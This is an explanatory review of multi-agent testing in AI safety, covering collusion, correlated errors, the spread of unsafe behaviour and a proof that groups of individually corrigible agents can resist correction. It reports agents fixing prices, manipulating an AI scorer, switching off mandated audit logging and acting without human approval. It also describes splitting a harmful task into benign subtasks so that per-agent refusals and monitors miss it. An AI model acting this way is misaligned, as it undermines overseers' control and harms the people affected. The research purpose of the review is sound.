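# Multi-agent testing in AI safety and the validation its findings need

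## What multi-agent testing is

In multi-agent testing, AI safety researchers put two or more AI agents in one setting and study how they behave together. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act over many steps, such as reading files, writing code, sending messages and making purchases. Most safety tests examine one agent at a time. But agents increasingly work alongside other agents, in places such as shared codebases and online markets, and it is unclear how much a test of one agent reveals about how several behave together.

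*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from software. The researchers took tasks from an existing coding benchmark and added a second request to each, so that the two would require conflicting changes to the same stretch of code. In a simplified version, one developer asks for a list to ignore capital letters when it sorts, and another asks for an option to sort in descending order. One piece of code can do both, but if two programmers each rewrite the sorting line, their changes will conflict. When the researchers gave both requests to a single agent running Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, it satisfied both in 62% of cases. When they split the requests between two copies of that agent, neither aware of the other, and merged the results, the merged code satisfied both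 in 16%. In an easier set of pairs, where the two changes only had to agree on a common interface, the single agent satisfied both requests in 86% of cases and the two copies did so in 57%.

Lack of skill explains only part of that drop. When agents worked in parallel on colliding requests, 58% of the failures were cases where each agent's half passed its own tests but no way of combining the halves passed the joint tests. Testing each agent separately would have missed these failures.

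### The basic terms

In a multi-agent test, two or more AI agents can affect one another through messages or a shared environment. In a single-agent test, one agent faces a task and no other AI agent can affect it. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts a system as multi-agent if it has separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. Ten copies of one model that exchange messages meet this definition, but a program that samples one model ten times and keeps the most common answer does not, because all ten samples belong to a single participant.

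An interaction effect is a change in behaviour that agents cause by affecting one another, compared with the same number of separate agents. In the coding example, the two unaware agents worked on separate copies of the codebase and could not affect each other before the merge, so their 16% is what two separate agents produce. To find an interaction effect, researchers have to let the agents interact and see what changes. When Mediratta and colleagues gave the pair a file for exchanging messages, the rate rose to 20%, and the best of their communication set-ups brought it to 32%. The gap between 62% and 16% therefore comes from dividing the work between agents that cannot see each other, and the interaction, if it had any effect, helped a little.

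Emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody wrote into any agent's instructions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add that the group must do something that none of its members does alone, which rules out "mere accumulations". For example, if thirty agents each make one small mistake, the thirty mistakes are not emergent behaviour.

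Non-compositional safety means that every agent has some safety property but the group lacks it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives the example of a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into benign-looking subtasks and had separate Claude agents carry them out. Each agent had the property of refusing harmful requests, but this did not protect against the campaign as a whole. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that testers should assemble the agents as the operator will deploy them and let them run together for many rounds, since such failures often need time to develop and a question-and-answer test will generally miss them.

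### Three meanings of "additional"

The case for testing groups is that they have additional dynamics that tests of their members miss. "Additional" can mean three different things here, and each needs different evidence.

A group may do more, or less, of something that its members already do alone. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents and single agents the same consultancy and software tasks. The teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, but this did not account for the whole difference, because the work they did hand in was also less harmful. Single agents also served clients at the expense of ethics, but the teams did so more. Supporting such a claim requires measuring the rate of the behaviour on the same task for a single agent and for the group.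 Yang and colleagues point out that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and the property at stake.

Other properties, such as collusion, can exist only in groups. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs set prices against one another, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they agreed on price floors by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Division of labour is a more desirable group property. In *CooperBench*, an earlier comparison of one coding agent with two, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw pairs of agents divide up roles or negotiate over who would do what, but only rarely.

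A single agent cannot form a cartel, so there is no single-agent rate to compare with. The sensible comparison is between groups, such as the same sellers with and without a communication channel, or between the price the sellers reach and the price competition would produce. Yang and colleagues state as a rule that when an effect is a relation among agents, the comparison has to preserve that relation, because without it there is nothing to measure. Single-agent tests can still be useful here, because an agent that matches every price its scripted rivals post has shown much of the disposition that makes a cartel possible.

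Finally, some behaviour is not additional, because a single agent would also show it if it received the same text. A message from a peer reaches a language model as words in its input, just as a file or a web page does. If an agent follows a harmful instruction from another agent, and would have followed the same words in a file, the group has contributed only a way to deliver the instruction. Yang and colleagues call such effects inherited, and warn that people easily mistake a failure in a multi-agent setting for one that depends on interaction.

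An experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how small the difference between multi-agent and single-agent testing can be. They trained a small language model on 120 synthetic documents mentioning that certain phrases can manipulate other language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it was told that another language model would do the scoring, and never when it was told that humans would. The behaviour clearly belongs among multi-agent risks because its target was an AI system. But it depended on a line of text about the scorer, so a test of one agent with that line would have caught it.

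Sometimes a group of agents causes damage through behaviour that each agent would also show alone. In an early version of another experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time to write a game, and 18 of them decided to create a branch of the code named "mvp-game-loop". Each was probably doing what it would have done alone. The names could collide only in a group, but 30 separate runs of a single-agent test would probably have predicted the collision with less effort.

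### Where the programme came from

Much of this vocabulary, and a good part of the agenda, comes from a report by Hammond and 43 co-authors, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They objected that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. They left out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, which amounts to excluding inherited effects.

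They sort failures into three modes by asking whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Although each model was correct by its own rules, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

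Conflict, in the broad sense used here, occurs when agents with different but partly compatible goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Overfishing a shared lake is the standard example.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers keep prices high at the expense of their customers. The authors expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

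Beneath these failures they identify seven risk factors:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training and competition favour undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops among agents that adapt to one another;
- problems of commitment and trust;
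- emergent agency, meaning goals or capabilities that belong to the collective;
- multi-agent security, meaning new kinds of attack and new targets for them.

The evidence behind the list is uneven, as the authors acknowledge. They offer a case study for every factor except emergent agency, which they say can only be discussed speculatively. Several of their own experiments used models that were already old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The taxonomy is best read as a list of things to look for.

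They made four recommendations on evaluation. Developers and researchers should measure how well models cooperate, and what biases and vulnerabilities they show when dealing with other agents. They should test for dangerous capabilities that appear or improve in groups of agents, including manipulation, collusion and overriding safeguards. They should run more open-ended simulations. Finally, they should check how well all of these tests match real deployments, since the value of the other three recommendations depends on this.

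The paper also predicted obstacles to multi-agent testing. Multi-agent tests inherit all the known problems of single-agent tests, including models that have already seen the test material and measures that do not capture what they claim to. Nobody had yet worked out in detail how most of the harms would come about, which made it hard to design tests for them. Agents from rival companies will meet in the world, so the companies may need to test them together, which could expose commercial secrets. Eighteen months later, after OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face, Anderson wrote that, with a few exceptions, current evaluations still fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do.

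### What a group can do and what it tends to do

Anderson's complaint covers both tests of capability, which measure what a system can do, and tests of propensity, which measure what it "tends" to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). The results can differ, because an agent that is able to run a cartel may never start one.

Capabilities and propensities also need different mathematical models. In the usual statistical model of a capability, the chance of success on a task only rises as the capability grows relative to the task's demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that this is wrong for propensities, because too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little. In its model, the chance of success is high inside an "ideal band" and falls on both sides. Across six families of language models, propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better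 than either did alone.

That work measured models individually, but trust between agents seems to follow the same pattern. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent did badly if it believed a peer who lied. In another, a group did badly if it ignored the one member who held the decisive fact. Anthropic notes that simply making the agents more or less sceptical would fix one failure and worsen the other.

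The distinction between capability and propensity affects test design. To measure a capability, a tester can order the agents to collude and see whether they manage it, but their success doesn't show whether they would collude unasked. To measure a propensity, the tester has to leave the choice to the agents, and the result will depend heavily on how the instructions describe the situation. For example, agents told to maximise profit have been given a strong hint about what counts as success, even though no one ordered them to fix prices.

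### What to ask of the evidence

A test result means little unless we know what the researchers compared and how strong a claim that comparison supports. For example, Anthropic had a swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum search open-source software for security flaws. The swarm found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the swarm used about 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories to which the independent agents were confined. Anthropic judges that the two methods were about equally efficient at finding flaws within those directories. The swarm's twelvefold advantage therefore mostly reflects its larger token budget and wider search area, not coordination.

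A study can also claim more than its design supports. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes fifteen risks and asserts that no examination of a single agent could predict them. The study holds the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and varies how the agents interact. This is a reasonable way to learn whether the form of interaction matters, but it compares groups with other groups, so it cannot establish that tests of single agents would have failed. The number of trials is also small. In one condition, collusion appeared in 3 of 5 trials, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

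*DUMA-Bench* (2026) is more careful about causes. It measures how secure an agent is when it works alone in an environment, and again when a simulated user can also talk to it and influence events. In the second setting, the exchange runs over many turns, the user can steer it, and the environment changes along the way. Because these differences are all introduced at once, the paper claims a gap in robustness between the two settings but does not attribute it to any single component.

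## Why a group of agents can behave differently from its members

A group of agents can fail even when each member does well in tests. The agents may all make the same mistake, or pick up bad behaviour from one another. They may each follow their own instructions and together produce a result that nobody wanted. Or someone may split a harmful task into parts so small that no agent sees the harm. Each mechanism is simple enough to work through on paper, which shows what must be true of the agents and their setting for it to occur.

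### Shared mistakes

Suppose 11 agents answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. The group is wrong only when at least six agents are wrong on the same question. If their errors are independent, this happens on about 0.03% of questions, or one in 3,400. If the agents always make the same errors, the group is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

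Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on 30% of questions a shared influence, such as a misleading document or a gap in their training, makes all the agents answer alike, while on the other 70% they err independently. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time on both kinds of question. The group is then wrong on about 3% of questions (30% of 10%, plus a negligible 70% of 0.03%), a hundred times the rate if all errors were independent. Adding more voters would hardly help, because nearly all of these errors are ones that every agent makes.

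A test that scores one agent gives 10% in all three cases. But the agents exchange no messages, so the problem is not an interaction effect. A tester can find it without assembling a group, by giving many separate copies of the agent the same questions and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

Anthropic has some evidence that copies of a model behave alike. Besides the 18 agents out of 30 that chose the same branch name, several agents in a fiction workshop called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no guidance on subject matter. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Anthropic also had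 agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the others, but all do badly if everyone defects. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which wrecked their total reward.

These observations make correlated errors plausible, but none provides a figure to replace the 30%. Most concern matters of taste, which have no wrong answer. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma could also talk to each other, which may explain some of their agreement. Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on Claude.

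The assumption of independence matters especially when one agent checks another's work. If a monitor has the same blind spots as the agent it watches, its approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. Anderson therefore recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally one from a different family. He also warns that if a feature of a codebase shared by many agents makes one of them misbehave, it may affect all of them at once.

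### Spread

Behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Epidemiologists describe the spread of disease with the reproduction number, which *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (2025) defines as the average number of new cases one case causes in a population where everyone else is still susceptible. For agents, a simple version is the number of other agents an affected agent contacts, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour.

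If each agent with a given behaviour contacts four others, and each of those has a 20% chance of adopting it, the reproduction number is 0.8. On average, the first agent passes the behaviour to 0.8 others, those pass it to 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents.

If each agent contacts six others instead of four, the reproduction number rises to 1.2. Each generation is then larger on average than the last, with about 6 agents in the tenth generation and 38 in the twentieth. Growth is still not certain, because the first few agents may convince nobody. If the number of agents that each one convinces follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events), the chain dies out by chance about 69% of the time. In the other 31%, it grows until it starts to run out of new agents.

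The agents in these two examples are identical. A single-agent test could measure the 20%, but not the number of contacts, which depends on the deployment. Raising that number from four to six turned a local problem into one that could reach a large part of the population.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to unsafe behaviour. It separates the chance that an agent invents an unsafe strategy from the chance that it adopts one from another agent. Even a tiny chance of invention can matter. If an agent invents an unsafe strategy in one decision out of 10,000, there is a 63% chance that this will happen at least once in 10,000 independent decisions. Whether the strategy then spreads depends on the reproduction number. Agents seem more likely to join unsafe behaviour than to start it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents that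 seldom did harm on ordinary tasks often continued harmful work that was already under way. However, *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that misaligned ideas spread between agents only in some models, while benign ones spread in all.

The simple formula assumes that every contact carries the same independent chance of adoption, and that affected agents rarely contact others that are already affected. Repeated contacts and shared causes of failure break these assumptions and move the threshold away from 1, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An average also doesn't show how unevenly agents spread an infection. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the infected agents that had plenty of time to pass the infection on infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the onward infections. When spread is this uneven, most chains end quickly and a few become very large, so a handful of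 test runs without a large outbreak is weak evidence of safety.

### Incentives

A group of agents can reach a bad result even when no agent makes an error or influences another's views, if each agent's best move makes things worse for the rest. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents were soon running programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

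A table with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Two agents share a queue, and each is told to complete as many of its own jobs as possible. Each cell gives the jobs completed per hour, first by agent 1 and then by agent 2.

| | Agent 2 asks sparingly | Agent 2 floods the queue |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 asks sparingly** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Agent 1 floods the queue** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

If agent 2 asks sparingly, agent 1 completes eight jobs by flooding and six by asking sparingly too. If agent 2 floods, agent 1 completes two jobs by flooding and one by asking sparingly. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each agent does better by flooding whatever the other does. Both therefore flood, and each completes two jobs instead of the six it would have completed if both had asked sparingly. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing only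 its own choice. The queue is blocked even though both agents followed their instructions and nobody asked for that result.

An agent tested with the queue to itself would get its jobs done. A better single-agent test would add scripted rivals, and might reveal that the agent floods the queue. But the harm from flooding depends on how many other agents do it.

The argument assumes that each agent cares only about its own jobs, that the agents choose only once, and that they cannot make binding agreements. If any of these assumptions fails, the agents may cooperate. For example, an agent that expects others to retaliate later may hold back now. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, all the agents defected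 even though they could talk to each other. Cooperation among agents can also harm others, as when sellers form a cartel to keep prices high.

### Divided work

Some tasks are harmful only as a whole. For example, a stalker could ask one agent where a woman works, another which gym near her office offers evening classes, and a third when the last class ends. Each question seems ordinary on its own, but the stalker could combine the answers to work out where to wait for her.

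An agent that refuses harmful requests would not refuse here, because the harm lies in the combination, which no agent sees. Making the agents better at recognising harm in what they do see would not help much. Developers could make agents refuse all requests in a dangerous field, and some do for the most dangerous fields, but Anderson points out that this may leave other fields open to such attacks. He also cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors which read each agent's activity separately fail against them.

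The mechanism needs a person or another agent to know the plan and assemble the parts. If a person does this, no test of the agents' intentions will find anything. If another agent does it and hands out the subtasks, that agent sees the whole plan, and testers should check whether it refuses. The mechanism can also work with only one agent. An agent that answers the three questions in separate conversations, with no memory between them, is in the same position as three agents, because no single conversation contains enough to reveal the purpose.

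Divided work can also go wrong with no bad intentions, as it did when Mediratta and colleagues split coding tasks between two agents.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

The best-developed theoretical result in this area is a proof in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) that a group can lack corrigibility even when all its members have it. Corrigibility is roughly the willingness to accept correction. Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and tends to repair safety measures that break. The proof uses a much narrower definition, under which an agent is corrigible if it values waiting for human approval at least as much as acting at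 once or switching itself off.

Agrawal and colleagues build on the model of one agent and one human in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). The agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much good or harm the action will do. It can act, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or wait. If it waits, the human, who knows the action's value, either approves the action or switches the agent off.

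If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, because the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones. But a human who sometimes errs may stop a good action or approve a bad one, so the agent will wait only if it is unsure enough of its own judgment. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when

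|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if it expects the action to be worth more than that, and switches itself off if it expects less.

In the main example, two agents each run one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent has switched off. The group is corrigible if both agents waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every Nash equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options.

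Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so the joint value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent then expects the following payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
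|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When agent 2 has switched off, agent 1 prefers waiting to launching, by 0.49 to 0.48. The bottom row shows the same preference for agent 2, so both agents are individually corrigible. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once it has launched, agent 2 does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Neither then gains by changing, and both launching is the only equilibrium in which the agents do not randomise. Launching is better here because an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

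To see when this happens in general, ask what agent 1's action adds once agent 2 has acted. Call the value of each action alone u₁ and u₂, and the value of both together f(u₁, u₂). Agent 1's action then adds

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂.

Agent 1 faces the one-agent game again, with z in place of u₁. If the two values simply add together, z equals u₁, so a group of corrigible agents is corrigible, however many agents it has. Otherwise, z has a different mean or spread from u₁ and may fall outside the range in which the agent waits.

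In the advertising example, z is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Its mean is 0.38, which is lower than 0.48, but splitting the budget also cuts the variance from 1 to 0.32. This narrows the waiting range to between −0.16 and 0.16. Less is now at stake in the manager's choice, and a mean of 0.38 is high enough that agent 1 doesn't wait. A bonus for running both actions can have the same effect. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when alone, but if acting together brings an extra 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 and no longer waits.

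In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example that depends on expectations instead. Two nations have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. If both systems wait for their governments, each nation gets 6; if both act, each gets 3; if only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system's best choice is therefore whatever it expects the other to do. Both systems waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both acting. The group counts as incorrigible because the second, worse equilibrium exists. We could not predict which equilibrium to expect by testing either system alone.

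The theorem shows that failures exist for some beliefs and some ways of combining values. Agrawal and colleagues call such failures "the norm" because they found them for many different formulas for the joint value, but this doesn't show how many real deployments resemble those formulas. An agent well inside its waiting range can keep waiting despite a small bonus. The definition of incorrigibility is also broad, since it counts a group as incorrigible when an agent prefers switching itself off to waiting, which is a much less alarming failure. This is the only kind of failure among the equilibria in one of the two non-additive cases that the paper plots.

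The result depends on human error, because no agent could gain by pre-empting a manager who always chose the best available option. The analysis also assumes two agents that move at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. The authors say that communication or taking turns might make matters better or worse. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) had already extended the off-switch game to several agents, using their uncertainty to keep them open to supervision, but Agrawal and colleagues note that its results cover only two special cases. All of this work describes agents that maximise expected value, which language models may do only roughly. The theorem does show that a group will not necessarily accept correction just because each member did so when tested alone.

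### Is another agent's message only text?

A sceptic could accept much of this and still doubt that multi-agent tests are needed. Another agent's message reaches a language model only as text, so the sceptic could argue that a tester can write the same text and show it to a single agent, which takes fewer resources than running several agents to produce it.

A group's behavior can sometimes be predicted by testing its members separately. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small language model, and let political posts spread through them. Each agent saw the post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. Separately, the researchers put the same question to single agents, 200 times for each combination of post, number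 of accounts followed and number that had shared. From these answers alone, they predicted how far the posts would spread in the full networks, including how many initial sharers it would take to set off a large cascade. The predictions were close for nearly every post and network.

But the researchers had to measure how agents responded to the number of contacts they had, as well as to the fraction who shared a post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When it saw 20 of 100 contacts share, the same fraction, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini averaged over the number of contacts, they usually predicted too much spread, but for a post on gun rights in a sparse network they missed a cascade that went from under 2% of the agents to about 73%. A tester who had measured only the response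 to fractions would have had accurate data on single agents and a false forecast for the group. The result also counts against the simple model of spread, because it means that an agent's chance of adoption is not fixed.

The successful predictions were also possible only because the setup was so simple. The agents had no memory, wrote no messages and gave yes-or-no answers, and apart from the post, only two numbers in their input changed. The researchers could therefore measure the response to every input that mattered. Agents that write freely to one another can receive too many different inputs for this. Even with only ten kinds of message and one message per round, ten rounds would allow ten billion possible sequences, and nobody knows in advance which of them a particular group will produce.

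Feedback makes it harder to predict a group's behaviour from tests of its members alone. An agent's reply changes what the others write next, which changes what the agent reads in the following round. A tester's fixed script stops matching what the group would write after the agent's first unexpected reply. Replaying recorded messages to a single agent can help establish what caused its behaviour, but someone has to run the group first to record them.

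*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a simulated software deployment in which agents exchanged reports they had written themselves and then configured their components, under a rule that audit logging had to stay on. In 503 of 2,400 decisions, an agent turned logging off. The researchers looked for the sets of messages behind each violation, removed those messages, and asked the agents to decide again. In the 485 cases they retested, the violation rate fell from 98% to 9%. The messages therefore produced most of these violations, and one could reproduce them by giving the same messages to a single agent.

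The text responsible for a violation is hard to find. In 61% of the retested cases the influence was redundant, meaning that several messages pushed towards the violation and the others could still cause it after one was removed. When the researchers removed the same number of messages but chose them by their individual scores, 49% of the decisions still broke the rule. Testing suspicious messages one at a time could easily have missed their combined effect. In another task in the same study, agents handled approvals for refunds and data exports under a rule about identity checks, and none of the 1,800 decisions broke the rule. It would have been hard to predict which of the two tasks would lead to violations.

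Anderson grants that single-agent tests might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but says they cannot show how a larger swarm would develop or what it could do. This seems right, because the more faithfully a tester tries to reproduce the messages a group would send, the more the tester needs other agents to write them and respond to the replies, which makes the test a multi-agent one.

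### How often any of this happens

Theory can predict the effects of a reproduction number of 1.2, but it cannot establish whether any real system has that number. Wu and colleagues stress that the number must be measured in a particular deployment, and that their own tests do not supply it. They also do not know how often agents go wrong unprompted. They ran each model on 20 ordinary tasks, and even a model that caused no harm in any of them could have a true rate of harm as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

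The other mechanisms have similar gaps. Applying the majority vote result requires knowing how often errors coincide, and applying the queue result requires the agents' actual payoffs. For divided work, we would need to know how often people or agents split up harmful tasks, which those who do it on purpose have strong reasons to hide. For corrigibility, we would need to know what agents believe about one another and how the values of their actions combine. Small changes in some of these quantities reverse the conclusion, as increasing the contacts from four to six did, so plausible guesses cannot replace measurement.

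## Experiments that compare one agent with a group on the same task

The most direct way to find out whether a group adds anything is to give the same task to one agent and to a group, and compare the results. The hard part is making the comparison fair. If the single agent has less time, less information or different instructions, those differences may cause any gap in the results, rather than the use of a group.

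### Agents that run a business

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* is the fullest comparison of ethical behaviour. Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams, which they call AI organisations, and repeated the experiment with five models. With some models the teams' work was much less ethical than the single agent's, and with others it hardly differed.

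In ten of the tasks, a client asks a simulated consultancy for a business plan, and the most obvious way to meet the request would harm somebody. The researchers modelled the requests on real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to earn 25% more from consumer lending within 18 months. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. The lender Countrywide paid $335 million to settle claims that it had discriminated against minority borrowers.

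In the consultancy, the agents are managers, specialists such as a cost analyst, and interns who each do one chore, such as searching the web. They email one another over several rounds, and a "communication director" writes the final proposal. The single agent gets the same request, a list of roles, and an instruction to simulate a discussion among members of a consultancy before writing its report. This is a better baseline than an agent given only the request, because mentioning expert roles might by itself change what a model writes. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times.

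Seven language models from different providers then graded every proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics rubric comes from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and covers matters such as discrimination, privacy and personal security.

The other two tasks involve writing software, and the researchers ran each 50 times. A project manager agent splits the work among coding agents, and each coder needs a colleague's approval before its code goes in. The baseline is one coding agent that does the whole project, with extra iterations to allow for the larger job. In one task, the software has to pick 50 news articles that will attract as many views as possible, with less than 5% misinformation. In the other, it decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, keeping down both the average cost and the number of missed cases. The goals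 conflict by design, because false articles attract more views on average and treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The scores are simple counts, so they don't depend on a grader's opinion.

#### The size of the gap

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the consultancy did, on the scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, either by declining to write the plan or by writing a completely different one, and the graders gave these responses 6.86 on average. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap fell to 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of the original gap. The remaining gap has a Cohen's d of 1.59, or 1.59 times the typical spread of scores within each condition, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

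The figure of 2.27 warrants some caution because agents probably refuse most often when a request is blatantly harmful. If so, removing refusals leaves the single agents with a milder mix of requests than the teams, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Language models may also be poor judges of ethics, so the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know which system had written a proposal or how the models had graded it, and they were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the plan, regardless of its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents 0.72 on average and the teams 0.38. The models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. People also rated the single agents higher, then, but with a Cohen's d of 0.87, about half the models' 1.74. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how well two people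 would have agreed.

The business score is harder to interpret. Its rubric covers whether a proposal addresses the client's actual problem "rather than pivoting to a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem". An agent that proposes responsible lending instead of predatory lending therefore loses marks for business and gains them for ethics. Because the business score partly measures willingness to do what the client asked, the two scores move in opposite directions, as would be expected. The software tasks avoid this problem, and their gaps were much smaller.

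#### Results for the other models

Shen and colleagues repeated all 12 tasks with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. They fitted a regression for each setting, with terms for working in a team, using the newer model, and the combination of the two. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
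|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | no significant change | no significant change |

The ethics gap shrank by about 90% in the consultancy and almost vanished in the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more ethical by about the same amount, so the gap stayed. A team of Opus 4.5 agents scored somewhat higher on ethics in that task than a single Opus 4.1 agent. In two consultancy scenarios, about a car plant and an election, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores, which the averages don't show.

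Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra alignment training for work as an agent, because its model card describes safety tests of such work, including tests with email. This is only a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways and nobody outside Anthropic can vary the training alone.

The remaining three models ran only the consultancy tasks. The main text reports gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 about as large as those for Opus 4.1. The appendix, however, describes similar business scores for teams and single agents, and mentions notably lower ethics scores only for teams that the researchers had told to ignore ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no gap, because single agents gave unethical advice too. With GPT-5-mini, single agents often did better business work than the teams, whose members kept failing to send emails or format them correctly.

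The GPT-4.1 result shows why the gap between a team and its members is a poor measure of safety on its own. If the members are unsafe, a team that is no worse than they are may still be unsafe.

The paper's title states a general rule, but this evidence supports only the claim that teams can be less aligned than single agents with some models and on some tasks. Shen and colleagues concede that they could not reproduce the gap with every model, but argue that finding it in some is reason enough to test teams separately. Testers therefore can't assume that a team will be less aligned than its members, or estimate the size of the gap from results on another model.

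#### Proposed causes

The researchers read the agents' messages to work out where the teams went wrong. One cause was that dividing the work left some agents considering only their own part of it. In the lending task, agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, went ahead with it, while agents that considered the whole request raised objections. Single agents always saw the whole request and always discussed its ethics.

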